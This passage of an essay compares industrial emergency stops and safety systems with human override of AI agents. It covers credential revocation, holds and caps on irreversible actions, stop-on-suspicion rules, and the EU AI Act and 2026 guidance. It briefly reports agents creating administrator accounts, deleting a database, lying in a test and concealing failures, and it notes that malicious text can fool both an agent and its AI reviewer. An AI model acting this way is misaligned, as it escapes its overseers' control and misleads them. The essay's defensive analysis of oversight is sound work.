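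Hazardous plants add a separate safety system, like the one that attackers reprogrammed in Saudi Arabia. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires engineers to consider how far to separate the safety system's sensors, valves, controllers and wiring from those of the ordinary control system. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives several reasons for separation. One failure is less likely to disable both systems, engineers can change the control system without touching the safety system, and an intruder in one has more trouble reaching the other. The guide describes four designs, and the table adds a rough equivalent of each for an agent.

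| Design | What the control and safety systems share | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No equipment or network | Staff cut the agent off from accounts and devices it cannot reach |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | A separate service receives the agent's status and can cut it off |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation | The stop is a separate service, but one administrator account controls both |
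| Common | The same controller | The stop button is part of the agent's own program |

Certified products exist for all four designs, but The 61508 Association warns that as the systems share more, security risks grow and independence becomes harder to demonstrate. Separate controllers were not enough at the Saudi plant, where the attack ran through the workstation that engineers used to program them. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear reactors, has separate design criteria for a protection system's independence, its failure modes and its separation from other systems.

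A short calculation shows why engineers care so much about independence. Suppose an operator fails to stop a dangerous event one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together one time in 1,000. But suppose that one attack in 20 disables both at once. The chance that nothing stops the event is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.051

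which is about 50 times as high. Making the automatic shutdown ten times as reliable would barely change the result.

A stop button in a chat window is a reasonable way to halt an agent that has made a mistake, but it may not reach programs the agent has already started elsewhere. An administrator can also stop an agent from outside, through the services it uses. When an agent sends a request to a payment system, it includes a credential, such as a password, a key or a temporary token. If an administrator tells the payment system to reject that credential, the agent's next request fails, whatever instructions it is following. Cutting the agent's network access from outside similarly blocks its requests to every service at once.

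Revoking a credential works only if the service checks it on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up, which lets an attacker keep using account functions that should need a fresh check. The agency recommends checking every request, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and refusing any agent or key that is not on a trusted list. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and does not renew itself, the agent loses access within 15 minutes, even if nobody has noticed the compromise.

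The comparison with an emergency stop fails when an agent can give itself new access, because a factory press can't add a second power supply to itself. OpenAI's agents, for example, created administrator accounts that responders had to find and remove. Agents can also start other agents, so responders need an up-to-date list of what is running. If an agent uses a dozen services, the organisation may have to revoke access a dozen times, whereas an emergency stop takes a single human action.

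ISO's rule about resets applies well to AI agents. Issuing new credentials should not restart the interrupted task, because the attacker's text may still be in the agent's memory or in a document it is about to reread.

### Somewhere safe to stop

HSE distinguishes between processes that become safe when someone cuts the power and processes that need continued action, such as emergency cooling. The second kind is more fragile because it relies on electricity and other supplies. ISO exempts machines that an emergency stop would not make safer.

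A user can safely pause an agent at any point while it is drafting a report. But pausing one halfway through moving a customer database, or just after it has switched off a firewall for maintenance, could make matters worse. For short jobs, programmers already use the *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect only if every step succeeds. For longer jobs, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions and a way to return to them. These copies have to be stored where the agent can't access them, or a hijacked agent could delete them along with the original.

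Restoring a database does not undo effects outside it. Nobody can make a stranger forget a private document, and Binance could not reverse the transfers of stolen funds. An override cannot restore a safe state after such actions, so it has to stop them before they take effect. Designers therefore need to sort an agent's possible actions by how reversible they are before anyone uses the agent, as the Directorate's guidance also recommends.

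Other agents run services that must continue. If an agent distributes work among a hospital's servers, stopping it without a replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it on for another minute. A simpler program that keeps the essential functions running would be the equivalent of emergency cooling, and it needs the same independence from the compromised part.

### Time to act

HSE expects plants to set alarms so that an operator has time to assess the problem and act. Stored water also gives a town's staff time to respond (two days in Braham). Software doesn't naturally provide this time, so designers have to create it, for example by delaying irreversible actions.

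Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, and every fifth action is irreversible, starting with the first harmful one. A person needs 30 seconds after an alert to stop the agent. If the alert arrives with the first harmful action, the agent completes 15 actions before it stops, three of them irreversible. Now suppose a separate system holds each irreversible action for 60 seconds and cancels it if someone stops the agent in that time. None of the three takes effect, and staff have 12 reversible actions to undo.

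The result is very different if the alert comes late.

| When the alert arrives | Irreversible actions with no hold | Irreversible actions with a 60-second hold |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3 | 0 |
| After five minutes | 33 | 27 |

The general rule is

irreversible actions completed ≈ rate × (time to alert + time to react − hold)

with zero as the minimum. The rate here is one irreversible action every ten seconds. A hold prevents all the irreversible harm only if it lasts at least as long as the alert and the reaction together. In the real incidents with AI agents, people took anywhere from days to months to notice, so a one-minute hold would have achieved little without a much faster alert.

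A hold also assumes that someone is watching, because the action goes ahead unless a person objects. If no one is watching at three in the morning, the hold may only postpone the harm. Requiring approval makes the action wait until someone agrees to it, but too many requests bring back approval fatigue. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

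A cap limits damage even when nobody is watching. If a payment system pays out at most $1,000 an hour on an agent's instructions, a day-long attack costs no more than $24,000. Caps work well for money and deletions but less well for secrets, because a single leaked file may do all the damage. Holds and caps also protect only against the actions their designers thought to include, whereas a water tower gives staff the same amount of time whatever stopped the pump.

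### A rule for stopping without a diagnosis

ISO's emergency-stop standard requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to consider its effects before using it. HSE cites similar guidance for safety alarms, under which the operator should have a written response to each alarm that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and should have trained in it. The three steps that Lanigan gave some of his truck drivers would probably qualify.

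HSE says that designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one time in 100 at best. Anthropic's testers failed to refuse a dangerous command 86% of the time. These figures suggest that an ordinary approval prompt falls far short of what plant engineers would count as a safeguard. They don't show that people are inherently worse at supervising agents than at supervising plants, because the testers had no alarm or drill for the dangerous command.

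A rule might require staff to stop an agent if it contacts a system outside its task, creates an account, asks to delete a log, or gives a report that doesn't match the log, and to investigate only afterward. In June, OpenAI's staff instead found an explanation for an alert and let the test continue. Their explanation was reasonable, which is why a rule made in advance would have been useful.

A rule of stopping on suspicion will cause many unnecessary stops. Whether they are worthwhile depends on the same calculation as for the pilots' collision alerts. If a stop wastes $200 of work and a hijacking would cost $100,000, it pays to stop whenever more than one alarm in 500 is real. The rule would be hard to follow if each stop closed a shop's website for a day. A safe state makes the rule practical by limiting the disruption from each stop.

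An operator can often see the danger from a machine, such as a hand near a blade, but a dangerous action by an agent may appear as one line in a log. The operator therefore needs a written list of the conditions that call for an override, and software should probably watch for them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends that agents stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This is a sensible safeguard against unintentional mistakes, but operators should not rely on it once an attacker is directing the agent.

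Organisations should test their procedures for containing a compromised agent, according to the same guidance. In a realistic drill, the organisation would revoke the agent's real credentials and then use an outside log to confirm that its actions had stopped. HSE asks for something similar in plants, where a protection system should indicate that it has been called on and that it has worked.

### Where agents differ most from machines

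Some of the differences help the operator. A program has no momentum, so it can stop between one action and the next, while a ship needs minutes to turn. A company can also rehearse a stop many times in a test environment without risking a real process.

An operator running many copies of an agent needs a single control that stops the whole group, even though it will halt some healthy agents too. If 100 copies of the agent in the earlier example go wrong together, they complete 1,500 actions in the first 30 seconds, 300 of them irreversible. A person who stops them one by one, at 30 seconds each, takes 50 minutes, and a 60-second hold expires before they stop the third copy. Copies also share the same weaknesses, so one malicious text could mislead all of them, whereas a town's pumps usually fail separately.

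Unlike a valve, an agent can also explain its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by researchers at Hugging Face and the institute Data & Society, points to evidence that agents' stated reasoning may not reflect why they acted and that their reports can conceal failures. It also cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An agent may also lie, as one did in the British test. If an operator asks a suspect agent what it is doing before deciding whether to stop it, the attacker may control the answer. The explanation may be useful later, alongside the logs.

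The lack of manual operation may be the hardest difference to remove through engineering. Crews in Ukraine could close breakers by hand, and Braham's two workers could run its water plant. If an agent has written and maintained software that no employee has read, stopping the agent may leave nobody able to continue the work, and managers who know this will be slow to stop it. Skills also fade without use, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that newcomers may never acquire them. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is uncertain how quickly this happens with agents. The paper proposes that employers rotate overseers, preserve their skills in the underlying work and train them to recognise fatigue.

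### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, designers must enable overseers to monitor a system's operation, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

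The article covers monitoring, stopping and the safe state. It does not specify that the stop must be independent of the AI system, or how much time an overseer should have. It does require oversight to be effective, and a stop button inside the agent's own program would not be effective against an attacker who controlled that program. Other parts of the Act deal with record-keeping and cybersecurity.

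Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

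The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* now requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules instead.

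Many agents with privileged access will probably fall outside Article 14, because the law classifies systems mainly by their intended use, not by what an attacker could do with them. Being able to delete a company's database does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI intended solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation. An agent that schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity might therefore not count as a safety component, even if a hijacker could use it to turn the pumps off.

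### What the 2026 guidance recommends

Official guidance is stricter than the law about which tasks agents should be given. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In July, ASD (2026) called for ways to interrupt or halt agents. In August, after an incident, ASD (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks and told individuals to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring an agent's actions.

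The May guidance covers nearly every part of a working override, but it is a long list with no ranking and little evidence about which measures work. It recommends human approval without specifying how many requests a person can judge properly. One of its better points is that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

AI companies' products rely more on software safeguards, such as sandboxes and automated review, although Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises vendors' guidance for neglecting the overseer. It finds that Anthropic emphasises the user's instructions at the start and the agent's requests for help later, while Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business describe the overseer's role but not how people behave during long periods of supervision. It argues that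 a human in the loop is useful only if they can "independently see into the loop".

### Fewer decisions, or more automation?

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions, such as which systems an agent may reach, how much it may spend and whether to use it at all. Wang and colleagues give a good reason for setting such limits. If a rule allows an agent to read only one folder, software can check every attempt exactly, whereas an AI reviewer has to guess whether opening another file is relevant to the task. Rules in ordinary language that the agent interprets are much weaker, "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

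Mistakes in larger decisions also do more damage. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of Replit's database to a sandbox that let the agent change live data during development work. They also warn that users tend to widen an agent's permissions with each "always allow" and seldom narrow them again. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules in advance blocked the fewest unrequested actions. These decisions therefore probably belong with specialists who have time to consider them, rather than with a user who wants to start a task.

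Others would rely mainly on automated safeguards, and the evidence for doing so is fairly strong. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and some failures happen too fast for anyone to stop. But malicious text that misleads an agent may also mislead its AI reviewer, whose accuracy can fall sharply on cases unlike those in its training, according to Wang and colleagues. The agent and reviewer would then fail together, like the operator and automatic shutdown in the earlier calculation.

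This objection applies to safeguards that interpret text, but hardly at all to those that only count or block actions. A payment cap holds regardless of what any document contains, provided the agent can't change the cap. HSE likewise tells plants to prefer simple technical measures to complex ones. But fixed limits can't distinguish a legitimate $500 payment from a fraudulent one, so an agent with varied work will still need some kind of judgement.

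Wang and colleagues propose combining automated filtering with human judgement on selected cases. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and both the agents and a person approve high-risk ones. It is uncertain whether the person adds much. Anthropic's testers caught very little that its reviewer had missed, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a filter had flagged. Neither group had a practised rule, an independent source of evidence, or much to lose. An experiment that gave people all three, and only a few requests a week, would be a fairer test of human approval.
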